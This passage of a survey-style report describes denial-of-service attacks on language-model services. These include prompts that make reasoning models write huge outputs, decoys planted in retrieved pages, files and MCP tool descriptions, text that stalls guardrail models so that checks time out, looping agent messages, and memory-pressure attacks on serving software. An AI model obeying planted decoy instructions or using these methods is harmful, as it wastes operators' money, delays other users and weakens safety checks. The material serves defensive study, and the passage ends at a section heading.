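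On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the small reasoning model in the earlier comparison, the attack raised the average answer to school maths problems from 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times the normal length. The doubtful opening alone raised the average to 8,088 tokens. Randomness weakened the attack less than it had weakened Engorgio, although the average still fell to 8,356 tokens at a temperature of 1.0.

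One published example suggests that a model may write past its usual length from confusion about the task as much as from "self-doubt". The prompt was a question about a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, preceded by the usual string of nonsense. The model treated the nonsense as an encryption puzzle, tried one theory after another about its meaning, and was still writing when it reached the cap of 16,384 tokens.

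Miao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the expected length of an answer:

*P* × [*M* + (1 − (1 − *q*)^*R*) / *q*].

Here *P* is the probability that the answer begins with the doubtful phrase, *M* is the number of tokens in that phrase, *R* is the number of further tokens the cap allows, and *q* is the highest chance of stopping at any later step. If *P* is 90%, *q* is 0.006% and the cap is 16,384 tokens, the expected length is at least about 9,400 tokens. If *q* is 0.2%, the bound falls to about 450. The bound is therefore high only when *q* is very low, and the proof assumes that more attention to the phrase keeps it low. The evidence for this assumption is a correlation, drawn from comparing failed and successful attacks.

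The gains were much smaller on other models. On the same maths problems, QwQ-32B's answers grew from 991 tokens to 3,298, and answers from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, grew from 253 to 1,980. A carefully worded request to be exhaustive, without any search, produced 2,634 tokens from QwQ-32B, about 80% as many as the full attack.

Prompts that Miao and colleagues found with gpt-oss-20b also worked to some extent on OpenAI's o3, whose weights are secret. They made its answers 1.9 to 2.7 times as long, depending on the set of questions. Prompts from the small DeepSeek model lengthened the full DeepSeek-R1's answers to the school maths problems by only about a quarter.

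For models without public weights, the researchers built a black-box version of the attack that tries a prompt, records how well it worked and uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next one. It made the small DeepSeek model write 7,847 tokens on average. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger and more recent model, answers to school maths problems grew from 240 tokens to 2,860. On harder tasks, which normally took thousands of tokens to answer, the answers became about 2.6 to 3.2 times as long.

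This version is less strictly black-box than AutoDoS because its objective, as the paper defines it, includes the probability of the opening phrase and the model's uncertainty at each step. An attacker who sees only the finished text would have to estimate both.

### When the output cap decides the result

The reported factors depend heavily on the output cap, because a response can't run past it. The table shows each result beside the largest factor the cap allowed, which is the cap divided by the normal length.

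| Attack and model | Normal length (tokens) | Length under attack | Cap | Factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned example, GPT-4o | 489 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Hidden trigger, Llama-2-7B | 135 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 121 | 121 |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 232 | 944 | 1,024 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Engorgio, Samantha | 314 | 3,952 | 4,096 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| RL-GOAL, Phi-3-mini | 2,687 | 11,061 | 16,384 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
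| Chatter Attack, small DeepSeek model | 424 | 13,346 | 16,384 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| Chatter Attack, QwQ-32B | 991 | 3,298 | 16,384 | 3.3 | 16.5 |

The two Samantha rows show the problem most clearly. The measured effect of Dong and colleagues' attack tripled when they raised the cap from 1,024 tokens to 4,096, even though the attack came equally close to the limit both times. The "13 times" in their summary therefore largely reflects the cap and how briefly Samantha normally answers. Similarly, the poisoned GPT-4o would have scored only 8.4 under a cap of 4,096.

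A model's normal answer length affects the factor just as much. Llama-2-7B with the hidden trigger and the poisoned GPT-4o both wrote exactly 16,384 tokens, but Llama-2-7B's factor is 3.6 times as large because its normal answers were much shorter. Factors for response time have the same weakness. In AutoDoS's server simulation, the Ministral model's response time rose from 0.6 seconds to 147, a factor of about 250, which is the figure quoted in the paper's summary. Gemma's rose from 4.6 seconds to 94, a factor of 20. Ministral's factor is about twelve times Gemma's, even though its response time under attack was less than twice as long.

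QwQ-32B's result is a better measure of the attack itself because the model's answers usually ended well before the cap. When an attack always reaches the cap, the experiments can't show how much longer the output would have been. No cap in the table exceeds 16,384 tokens, about an eighth of the 128,000 that some current commercial models allow.

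## What changes when models reason at length or act as agents?

The attacks in the previous section had to keep a model from ending its answer. A reasoning model often writes thousands of tokens without this interference, because its developers trained it to work through a problem before answering.

Language models learn to limit the length of their responses from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning weakens that limit. Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 add this kind of training, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to a correct result. No example sets the length of that reasoning, so if another 5,000 tokens of checking turn a wrong answer into a right one, training makes long checking more likely.

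The length of a model's reasoning depends largely on how difficult the question is for it. On Qwen3-32B, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 1,394 tokens for simple factual questions and 12,662 for problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The AIME problems are only about 120 tokens long, so input length barely predicts how much reasoning will follow.

How hard people find a problem doesn't reliably predict how long a model will reason about it either. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on several kinds of problem. The three models averaged 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suggest that a model can check each step of a Sudoku and go back when it finds a mistake, but has less reason to go back on a problem beyond its ability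 because it can't identify which steps are wrong.

*Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models received questions that lacked a fact needed to answer them. The models tended to loop through redundant reasoning instead of declining to answer.

The output cap still applies, and for some models almost nothing else limits the length of a response. Under one version of Liu and colleagues' attack, the model Nemotron averaged 32,530 output tokens, just short of its cap, and the average varied by only about 1% between repeated runs.

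### Short questions that take a long time to answer

ReasoningBomb, an attack by Liu and colleagues, uses one reasoning model to write short, coherent puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. The researchers tested the puzzles on ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Two of the ten were not reasoning models.

The most effective version made models generate an average of 18,759 tokens per question, counting reasoning and answer, which was 6 to 7 times as many as benign queries did. Averages for individual models ranged from 2,689 for Kimi-K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2.

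ReasoningBomb's puzzles drew only about 1.6 times as many tokens as real competition problems from AIME 2024, on which the same ten models averaged 11,926. An attacker who copied old competition problems would get about four times the normal output. Reinforcement learning increased that further, but most of the output comes from the models' ordinary response to a hard question.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a service could detect the puzzles, using Qwen3-32B as the target. One detector looked for statistically unusual text. Another used GPT-4o to judge whether the question seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning, and a third had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together they flagged 1.6% of the puzzles, but caught every prompt from Engorgio and AutoDoS, two of the attacks in the previous section.

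The same detectors flagged 1.1% of the genuine AIME problems, so they hardly distinguished the attack from honest use. This may be because a coherent puzzle that requires a lot of computation looks much like a question from a maths student. A stronger judge than GPT-4o might do better, and the test covered only one target model.

ThinkTrap, which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, needs no access to a model's internals. It sends a prompt, counts the tokens that come back and uses the count to choose the next prompt. Promptfoo's *LLM Infinite Thinking DoS*, an entry in a database of attacks, lists eight target models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1.

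Li and colleagues report that their search consistently found prompts that led to excessively long outputs. A survey by Gu and colleagues puts these outputs at 50 to 100 times the tokens of a standard request. The title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to "infinite thinking", but one of the eight models they tested was Llama 3.2 3B, a small model without a separate reasoning mode, so at least some of the long output was ordinary text.

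This kind of search slows down as it finds stronger prompts, because the attacker has to wait for each long answer and may have to pay for it. When Liu and colleagues timed seven prompts of increasing strength, response times ranged from 23 seconds for the weakest to 191 seconds for the strongest. They avoided the wait by training a small network to predict response length from an open model's internal state. The resulting puzzles also worked on other models, including ones with secret weights.

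Li and colleagues designed their attack to work within a limit of ten requests a minute. At that rate, ordinary answers of 400 tokens total 4,000 tokens a minute, while answers of the average length ReasoningBomb produces total nearly 190,000.

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disguised parts of ordinary questions so that a model had to decode them first. This raised o3's average response on a set of programming tasks from 769 tokens to 2,153, with no loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024 problems, which o3 already answered at length, the average grew by a factor of only about 1.4, from 8,571 tokens to 11,798.

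### Text planted where a model will read it

Chatbots and agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, such as web pages, documents and code. Anyone who can change that text can insert instructions that add to the model's work, without sending the service a request. Security researchers call planting instructions this way indirect prompt injection.

Kumar and colleagues placed a decoy problem in text that an application fetches when a user asks a question, with wording that gave the model a reason to solve it. The model works through the decoy before answering, and the user usually still gets a good answer. Many services hide the reasoning, so the user may notice only a delay, while the company running the application pays for the extra tokens.

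The largest measured increase in reasoning length was 46-fold, for o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. The table shows o1's average reasoning length on all five question sets, with clean text and with the same decoy added.

| Question set | Clean text (tokens) | With decoy (tokens) | Factor | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 | 7,280 |
| FreshQA (general facts) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 6,580 |
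| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 | 6,600 |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 | 6,360 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 | 6,410 |

The decoy added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens, whatever the question. The 46-fold increase on SQuAD is so high because o1 normally needs little reasoning to answer those questions. For an operator estimating the bill, "about 7,000 extra tokens per request" is therefore more useful than "46 times".

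The effect was smaller on other models. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning increased 20-fold on SQuAD but at most roughly doubled on the last three datasets in the table, which use long stories.

The decoy can also have little effect on a capable model. When Zhu and colleagues added it to programming tasks, o3 wrote 951 tokens instead of 769. QwQ-32B spent much longer on a harder set of tasks, but its accuracy fell from 63% to 15%, which a user would soon notice. The decoy probably stands out more in a programming task than in the retrieved articles for which Kumar and colleagues designed it.

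Kumar and colleagues have since tested three coding agents by planting decoys in the files that the agents read. The number of reasoning tokens grew by a factor of 1.1 to 4.3 in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and by 10.1 to 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. All the finished programs passed their tests. Reasoning tokens alone understate the extra work because the agents sometimes wrote additional files to solve the decoy. In the test where Claude Code's reasoning grew most, by a factor of 2.8, its output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545.

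Newer models haven't clearly become more resistant. On the FreshQA questions, the decoy led GPT-5 to write about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,200 for o3-mini. Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is growing, but for OpenAI's models that depends on which older model is used for comparison. The older o1 wrote 7,150 tokens on the same questions, about twice as many as GPT-5.

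How well these attacks work also depends heavily on the setting. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on o1, ReasoningBomb increased reasoning by only about 12%, while OverThink increased it more than 14-fold. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OverThink's decoys produced 7,929 tokens on average, less than half of ReasoningBomb's 18,759. Each group found its own attack far stronger under the conditions it had designed that attack for, so neither ranking is good evidence of which would do more damage elsewhere.

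### Tools that prolong an agent's work

An output cap limits one response, but an agent may call the model many times for a single task. With a cap of *M* tokens per call, an agent that makes *n* calls can generate up to *nM* tokens.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, exploited this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An agent decides how to use a tool partly by reading its text description. The researchers altered the descriptions and the messages a tool's server sends back, so that the agent kept calling the same tool and wrote a long message each time. Eventually the server returned the correct result and the agent finished the user's task.

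Six models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 output tokens per query under this attack, although the cap on each response was 16,384 tokens. In 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and the test set, the agent both entered the long chain and completed the task.

The paper's highest figure, a 658-fold increase in cost, is for Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 output tokens with the malicious server and 87 with the normal one. At $10 per million output tokens, the cost of the query would rise from about a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. These amounts leave out input tokens, which also increase because the agent has to send the model a longer history at each call.

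The lowest factor was 65.5, for Seed-32B. That model wrote 85,037 tokens, more than Mistral Large did, but its normal responses were also longer, at 1,298 tokens. All the test tasks were short and needed only one tool. If an agent normally used 50,000 tokens on a long programming job, an extra 57,000 would only about double the total.

The long chains used a lot of GPU memory. With 25 queries running at once, peak KV cache use rose from less than 1% to between 35% and 74%, depending on the model. A separate, harmless workload on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed.

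Monitors that read the agent's full record flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Two of the monitors were safety models built to look for dangerous content, which a long exchange with a tool doesn't contain. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues ran all their experiments in a simulator with prepared tool results, so agents in commercial use might behave differently. The attacker also has to persuade someone to connect an agent to the malicious server, or take over a server that people already use.

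An agent can make a long chain of tool calls without any single call looking odd. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) describes a malicious server installed alongside normal tools. Each call the server prompts is trivial or plausible, but together the calls form a cycle.

### Delaying the model that checks the agents

Many agents have a guardrail, a second model that reads what the agent has seen and what it proposes to do, then allows or blocks the action. The agent must wait for this decision before every action. The guardrail's input includes any web pages and files the agent has opened, even those an attacker wrote.

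Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found text that makes a guardrail produce a very long analysis. Six earlier attacks, including OverThink and ReasoningBomb, raised guardrails' output by only 20% at most. A guardrail is instructed to assess content for risks, so it inspects a puzzle instead of trying to solve it. The new attack presented material that looked like part of the safety assessment, and the guardrail kept assessing.

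The researchers developed the text on one small open model and tested it on eight others, including models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The guardrails generated 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual. In tests with complete agent systems, the largest increases in latency were 148-fold in a group of cooperating agents, 131-fold in a web-browsing agent, 36-fold in a coding agent and 18-fold in an agent operating a desktop computer.

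Several agents often share one guardrail. If a poisoned document occupies it for minutes, agents that never opened the document have to wait too. The operator can set a time limit, but must then decide whether to allow an action when its check doesn't finish. Allowing it lets the attacker get past the guardrail, and blocking it stops legitimate work.

### Messages that keep agents calling one another

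Agents can also read each other's messages and pass work on. *Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message with no end condition that sets off further calls as it circulates. Liang calls the result "agent-borne" DDoS because the agents produce the traffic.

Liang and four co-authors tested six agents with 12 models. Gu and colleagues give the peak results as a 51-fold increase in the calls made by one agent and a 229-fold increase in 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of requests finish) when several agents were involved. The 229-fold delay doesn't mean that the agents did 229 times the work, because response times can grow enormously once a service nears its capacity, as the queue formula showed.

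Other loops end in a crash. In a test from *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), two websites under an attacker's control led a pair of agents to delegate a task to each other in a cycle that their software couldn't resolve, and the run stopped with an error. The user lost the service even though the model wrote little. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of blocking that spreads through groups of agents. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues) blames weaknesses of this general kind on agents' lack of comprehensive limits on resource use.

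### How far the comparison with botnets goes

Agents that read planted text resemble a botnet in that the load comes from many legitimate accounts, none of which belongs to the attacker. Blocking those accounts means blocking customers. Limiting each account's usage protects the provider, but an agent that has used up its owner's quota on a decoy is no longer available to its owner.

Unlike a botnet's operator, the author of a planted web page has little control over the target or timing of an attack. The page has no effect until someone asks a question that leads a model to read it, and users send such questions at different times and to different companies. Gu and colleagues note that these attacks depend on how highly a search system ranks the planted text and whether its filters let the text through.

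The load may also be small for a large provider. If models read a planted page 10,000 times a day and each reading adds 7,000 tokens, they generate 70 million extra tokens a day, or about 810 a second. That is roughly a fifth of what one GPU could generate in the earlier examples. At $10 per million tokens, the extra tokens would cost the affected companies a total of $700 a day. This could be a serious expense for a small company whose chatbot reads the page often, but it wouldn't bring down a large model service.

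Recursive messages come closer to a botnet because the agents keep making calls without waiting for a person's request. The attacker still has less control than a botnet's operator, who can send new commands to the hijacked machines. An agent stops when its owner closes it, its budget runs out or its software reaches its step limit.

This resembles a reflection attack because a small piece of text sets off much more work through a third party. But the attacker doesn't forge a return address. The model service does the extra work itself, and the customer whose agent read the text often pays for it.

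In a reflection attack, the attacker must send a new request for every reply that reaches the victim. Someone who plants a page for models to read writes it once, and each later reading takes no further work from the attacker. The ratio of the victim's work to the attacker's therefore grows for as long as models keep reading the page.

A flood is usually easy to notice because it knocks a service offline. OverThink and the malicious tool servers are harder to notice because most users still get what they asked for. The owner may find out only from a larger bill or a slower service, and then has to work out which of the many texts the agent read was responsible. Deleting that text or blocking the page stops the attack from that source, with no need to clean up millions of infected devices.

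## Do an attacker's long answers slow down other users?

Most of the experiments described so far measured how many tokens the model wrote for the attacker, or how long the attacker waited for them. But a denial-of-service attack has to harm other users. If an attacker waits five minutes for 10,000 tokens of gibberish while everyone else gets answers at the usual speed, the operator has lost some computing time but the service is still available.

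Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker's long answers slow down other users, running Qwen3-8B under vLLM on a 48 GB GPU with a batch size of 16. They mixed ordinary requests with prompts from LoopLLM, an earlier attack that makes a model repeat itself. When 50% to 75% of the requests were hostile, other users' time to first token (TTFT) rose by only about 3% to 5.7%, and their time per output token (TPOT) rose by about 7%, or 5 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that such attacks are largely ineffective against modern serving software because they mainly delay the attacker.

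That conclusion is too broad, because long answers made some users wait for most of a minute in other tests in the same paper. The protection does exist, but it fails under some conditions, which can be explained by how it works.

### How continuous batching protects other users

Suppose a GPU has 16 places in its batch, and an attacker fills four of them with answers that take four minutes each. Ordinary answers take 12 seconds. Under continuous batching, the other 12 places remain available to other users, and one comes free about every second. A new request starts at once if a place is free. If none is free and no queue has formed, it waits about a second.

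Wang and colleagues put an upper limit on the delay. If the service has plenty of memory and is using less than 1 − 1/*B* of its capacity, one hostile request adds on average at most

*T* / *B*

to another user's TTFT. Here *B* is the number of places in the batch and *T* is the time the GPU needs for prefill of the hostile prompt. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, the limit is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer doesn't appear in the formula at all.

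An attacker's long answers affect whether the formula applies, because each one occupies a place that other users could have used. In the example, 16 places can produce 80 ordinary answers a minute, but 12 can produce only 60. Customers notice nothing if they send 40 requests a minute, but if they send 70, the queue grows until the attack ends.

The small rise in TPOT comes from the KV cache, since the GPU has to reread the attacker's part of it at every step too. When the researchers profiled the GPU, they found that the attention step took longer as the cache filled, while steps that don't use the cache took the same time as before. The time for one decode step is therefore roughly

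fixed time + (size of the KV cache in use / memory bandwidth).

This slowdown affects everyone in the batch, but it is limited. By the earlier count for Qwen3-8B on this GPU, even a full cache makes each step read 2.6 times as much data.

### What happens when the cache is full

As an answer gets longer, its total memory use over time grows faster than the time it occupies a place. The cache grows with each token, so an answer of *L* tokens holds about *L*/2 tokens in memory on average (leaving the prompt aside), for a time proportional to *L*. Its total memory use over time therefore grows with *L*². An 8,000-token answer occupies its place 20 times as long as a 400-token answer, but its total memory use is 400 times as large.

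The GPU in this example has room in its cache for roughly 180,000 tokens. If it is generating many 8,000-token answers, some just begun and others nearly finished, they take up about 4,000 tokens each on average, so about 45 of them fill the cache.

New requests then have to wait for memory. vLLM's scheduler takes them in order of arrival, and if the first one doesn't fit, it admits none of the others. Suppose there is room for 3,000 tokens, and the first request in the queue is a 5,000-token document, followed by ten 200-token questions from other people. All ten questions would fit, but they have to wait too, which is called head-of-line blocking. The request at the front may well come from an ordinary customer, since the attacker only has to keep the memory full. The others wait until enough running answers finish, which can take minutes, even if the GPU has spare computing capacity.

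Running answers also need more memory as they grow. When one needs another block of memory and none is free, the scheduler evicts a request, normally the most recently admitted one. This rule favours an attacker's long answers that have been running for minutes over a customer's newly admitted request.

Recent versions of vLLM discard the evicted request's keys and values. To resume the request, the GPU has to run prefill again on the prompt and everything the model had written so far. For 8,000 tokens of Qwen3-8B, that takes about 1.3 seconds on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is as long as 37 decode steps normally take. Near the memory limit, a few extra tokens from the attacker can be enough to trigger an eviction. Software can reduce the recalculation by reusing stored text, so Wang and colleagues treat full recalculation as an upper bound.

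The evicted request goes back to the front of the queue. It now needs more memory than it did when it first arrived, so it can block the requests behind it. If the scheduler keeps admitting and evicting requests, the GPU spends more and more of its time redoing work.

### Delays on a server under memory pressure

Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, to put pressure on this shared memory. They compared it with LoopLLM and two attacks from earlier sections, Engorgio and ExtendAttack, which they sent at fixed intervals. They ran vLLM with its default settings on one GPU, with ordinary requests arriving at random. The table shows ordinary users' delays, averaged over five runs. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests got their first token.

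| Model and attack | Mean TTFT (s) | 99th-percentile TTFT (s) | Mean TPOT (ms) | Evictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no attack | 0.15 | 0.27 | 35 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.24 | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 11.90 | 80 | 538 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoopLLM | 1.80 | 58.05 | 114 | 1,104 |
| Qwen3-8B, Fill and Squeeze | 11.05 | 400.13 | 194 | 618 |
| Gemma3-12B, no attack | 0.13 | 0.21 | 68 | 0 |
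| Gemma3-12B, Engorgio | 0.13 | 0.20 | 68 | 0 |
| Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM | 3.46 | 36.83 | 126 | 3,414 |
| Gemma3-12B, ExtendAttack | 10.55 | 52.71 | 164 | 3,179 |
| Gemma3-12B, Fill and Squeeze | 97.83 | 167.73 | 244 | 1,367 |

Delays varied widely between users, which the means don't show. LoopLLM's mean of 1.80 seconds on Qwen3-8B would result if 97 users in 100 waited the usual 0.15 seconds and the other three waited 55 seconds. On a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the mean under LoopLLM was 1.07 seconds but the 99th percentile was only 0.56 seconds, so fewer than one user in a hundred experienced nearly all of the delay.

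With Fill and Squeeze on Gemma3-12B, by contrast, the mean was 98 seconds and the 99th percentile was 168, so long waits must have been normal. The model's size is probably part of the reason. Its twelve billion parameters take up 24 GB at two bytes each, which leaves about 19 GB for the cache on this GPU, compared with 26.8 GB for Qwen3-8B.

The number of evictions is a poor guide to how long people waited. LoopLLM caused nearly twice as many evictions as Fill and Squeeze on Qwen3-8B, but a much shorter mean wait. A scheduler can evict many requests and still admit new ones between evictions. The wait for a first token becomes very long when the queue stays blocked.

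The Fill and Squeeze attack increased time per output token (TPOT) on Qwen3-8B by a factor of 5.6, more than twice what rereading a full cache could explain. Evictions presumably account for the rest, since a user whose request is evicted partway through an answer gets no more text until the GPU has rebuilt that request's cache.

Compared with the strongest existing attack on each model, Fill and Squeeze made mean TTFT about 6 times as long on Qwen3-8B and 9 times as long on Gemma3-12B. On the DeepSeek model, mean TTFT was less than half as long, at 5.31 seconds compared with 13.29 for ExtendAttack alone. On this comparison, the paper's table supports much less than the introduction's claim that Fill and Squeeze slows TTFT 20 to 280 times as much as existing attacks. Fill and Squeeze caused longer delays when the researchers ran it with ExtendAttack's prompts, with mean TTFTs of 35.95 seconds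 on Qwen, 104.50 on Gemma and 16.08 on DeepSeek.

### Why LoopLLM was harmless in one test and harmful in another

LoopLLM raised other users' time to first token by a few percent in the first test and by a factor of 12 in the second, although both tests used the same model and type of GPU. The results most likely differed because of how full the memory was.

With a batch size of 16, even 16 answers of 8,000 tokens would take up only 128,000 tokens, about 70% of the cache, so the scheduler would not have needed to evict or refuse any request for lack of memory. vLLM's default settings allow far more than 16 requests at once, so the cache can fill before the number of requests reaches its limit. The 1,104 evictions are direct evidence that the cache did fill, because vLLM evicts requests only when memory runs short. The formula for the maximum delay assumes that memory never runs short.

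If 5 milliseconds was a 7% increase, the normal TPOT in the first test was about 70 milliseconds, twice the figure in the second. The two tests must therefore have differed in more than load, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. But when Wang and colleagues raised the hostile share of a constant stream of requests, the older attacks delayed other users more and more, as the memory explanation predicts.

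Engorgio also fits the explanation. It sent 4,613 requests to Qwen3-8B, compared with LoopLLM's 295, but caused no evictions and didn't delay anyone's first token. The amount of memory the requests held mattered more than their number.

Fill and Squeeze failed to delay first tokens on Llama-3.1-8B. The mean time to first token was 127 milliseconds under attack and 144 without it, with only 27 evictions. The researchers attribute this to a context limit of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to end answers early. Meta built the model to handle 128,000 tokens, so the limit presumably came from the test's configuration. Users still got their text more slowly, because the time per output token rose from 32 milliseconds to 54.

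The protection also depends on the serving software. On SGLang, another widely used program with continuous batching, long answers did far more damage without any special strategy. LoopLLM produced a mean TTFT of 12.65 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 267 seconds on Gemma3-12B. On the latter model, Fill and Squeeze produced a mean of 212 seconds, and even Engorgio, which had no effect on that model under vLLM, produced 201.

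Wang and colleagues trace this to how SGLang reserves memory. Unlike vLLM, SGLang sets aside room in advance for the output a request might produce, up to 4,096 tokens, and stops admitting requests when no unreserved room is left. With a cache of 180,000 tokens, about 44 requests that allow long answers would reserve all the room while most of the memory was still empty. Reserving memory should reduce evictions, but it lets an attacker block the queue sooner.

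Continuous batching protects other users as long as the service has free batch slots and memory. The phrase "largely ineffective" fits a lightly loaded vLLM server, but it doesn't fit the paper's own results for a busy one.

### Evidence from other servers

Several of the papers that introduced long-output attacks also report damage to a server. Their results range from a few milliseconds of delay to a crash, partly because they used very different software and partly because some measured how long the attacker's requests took.

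Miao and colleagues used the set-up closest to a modern service. They tested Chatter Attack on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model running under vLLM, which uses continuous batching, on one Nvidia A800 data-centre GPU. The server received 20 requests a minute, two of them hostile. The time to first token doubled or tripled, and generation speed fell from about 80 tokens a second to less than 60.

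In a separate test with similar traffic, average TTFT rose from 22.4 milliseconds to 40.1, a difference no chatbot user would notice. The number of requests running at once rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and cache use rose from 0.1% to 17.3%. At that rate, about 100 running requests would fill the cache. These measurements show a slower server with more than four-fifths of its cache free, not the GPU exhaustion and complete service failure that the paper's introduction mentions in extreme cases. Like the first test by Wang and colleagues, they show that a tenth of the traffic can multiply the server's work without making anyone wait long if the server has spare memory.

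Li and colleagues brought down a server by sending it ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer hardware from 2018. The researchers estimated that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. After the 80th prompt, the server ran out of GPU memory, and many requests failed or timed out. It partially recovered but remained very slow and was approaching another crash.

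This server used the Transformers library, whose standard generation function doesn't do continuous batching. It also had very little capacity. When the researchers cut off every answer at 256 tokens, the service still slowed down significantly, and it kept up only when the limit was 128. Ten 256-token answers a minute come to about 43 tokens a second, so a few people chatting normally would have overloaded it too.

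The result from their second server is harder to dismiss. That server ran a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B chips, Huawei's data-centre processors, with 64 GB of memory each. The serving program, MindIE, handled requests in the order they arrived. At ten hostile prompts a minute, the service collapsed after several tens of prompts, even with a filter that stopped repetitive answers. Memory limits alone could explain that number. The model's parameters take up about 140 GB at two bytes each, leaving at most 372 GB of the 512 GB total for the cache. If answers could run to 32,768 tokens, as in the smaller test, about 34 full-length answers would fill it.

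In both experiments, the researchers describe sending only hostile prompts, so the delays they recorded were to the attacker's own requests. An ordinary user would have joined the same queue, though, and a crash affects everyone. The fall in throughput to 1% of normal, mentioned near the start, appears in the paper's introduction and concerns a different set-up from either experiment.

The 250-fold rise in latency that Zhang and colleagues report for AutoDoS is even weaker evidence of delays for other users. Their table compares AutoDoS requests with ordinary ones, and its latency figure is the reciprocal of throughput. A request for a very long answer takes 250 times as long to finish as a request for a short one, and it would do so even on a server with no other users.

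They also report that total access time was 15.4 seconds in normal use, 12% of it spent waiting, and 277.2 seconds under attack, 42.4% of it spent waiting. The increase in waiting time, from about 2 seconds to 118, is closer to a measure of denied service. But the time spent producing the answer also grew, from 14 seconds to 160. Either the server was generating ordinary answers at less than a tenth of its normal speed, or the timed requests included the attacker's long ones.

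The server in the AutoDoS test crashed while running eight hostile requests in parallel, although 64 ordinary requests used only 45% of its memory. Eight answers of 8,192 tokens, the longest most of the tested models could write, total about 66,000 tokens, and the 48 GB GPU in the earlier example could hold nearly three times that many. A server whose scheduler evicts requests when memory runs short should also slow down rather than crash. The result shows that a hostile request can take much more memory than an ordinary one, but eight such requests probably wouldn't bring down a server like the one Wang and colleagues used.

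In ReasoningBomb, Liu and colleagues simulated a service where 10% of requests were hostile and each response was capped at 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took 64.3% of the compute time, and ordinary customers' throughput roughly halved. On average, a hostile request therefore used about 16 times as much compute time as an ordinary one.

Throughput can fall like this only if the service has no spare capacity. By these figures, the hostile requests raise the total work to 2.8 times what it was. A service that normally runs below about 36% of capacity could handle the extra work, assuming the work adds up and the number of ordinary requests stays the same.

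### When extra work becomes an outage

Besides spare capacity, limits and sharing, Gu and colleagues point to whether delays accumulate and what happens to late results.

A service's spare capacity for long answers depends on its free places and free memory. If each token takes 35 milliseconds, about ten 8,000-token answers a minute would keep the 180,000-token cache full on an otherwise idle GPU. Ordinary customers' requests already fill part of the cache, so an attacker needs fewer. When Wang and colleagues replayed real traffic patterns, their attack cost 40% less at busy times than at quiet ones. They also observed a commercial deployment of a 235-billion-parameter model, where cache use reached 63% under production traffic. They did not attack that deployment, and measured damage only on their own test machines.

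Halving the cap on output length means an attacker needs about four times as many requests to fill the same cache, because memory use grows with the square of the answer's length. If the cap is so low that the batch runs out of places before the cache fills, the attacker needs only about twice as many.

The attack also has to last long enough for a queue to form. An 8,000-token answer takes nearly five minutes to write at 35 milliseconds a token, so the cache fills gradually, and a short burst may end before anyone has to wait. The cache can then take minutes to empty after the last hostile request. If a queue has formed, ordinary customers keep waiting after the hostile answers have ended, until the service clears the backlog.

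Only people whose requests go to the affected GPUs have to wait. If a service runs a separate copy of the model on each of 1,000 GPUs and an attacker fills the cache of one, about one customer in a thousand notices. The service normally decides where each request goes, so hostile requests spread across the GPUs and the attacker has to raise the load on all of them. A company that runs its chatbot on a single GPU doesn't have this protection, and nearly all of the experiments above used one GPU or one small server.

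A delay becomes an outage when it lasts longer than customers or their software will wait. If an application gave up after 30 seconds without a first token, most users of the Qwen3-8B server would probably still have got an answer under Fill and Squeeze, but most users of the Gemma3-12B server would not. These timeouts can also add to the load. If the server doesn't cancel an abandoned request, the GPU keeps generating an answer that nobody will read, and if the application retries automatically, the same customer joins the queue twice. Enough retries can keep a service overloaded after the attacker has stopped.

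## Have real AI services been taken down this way?

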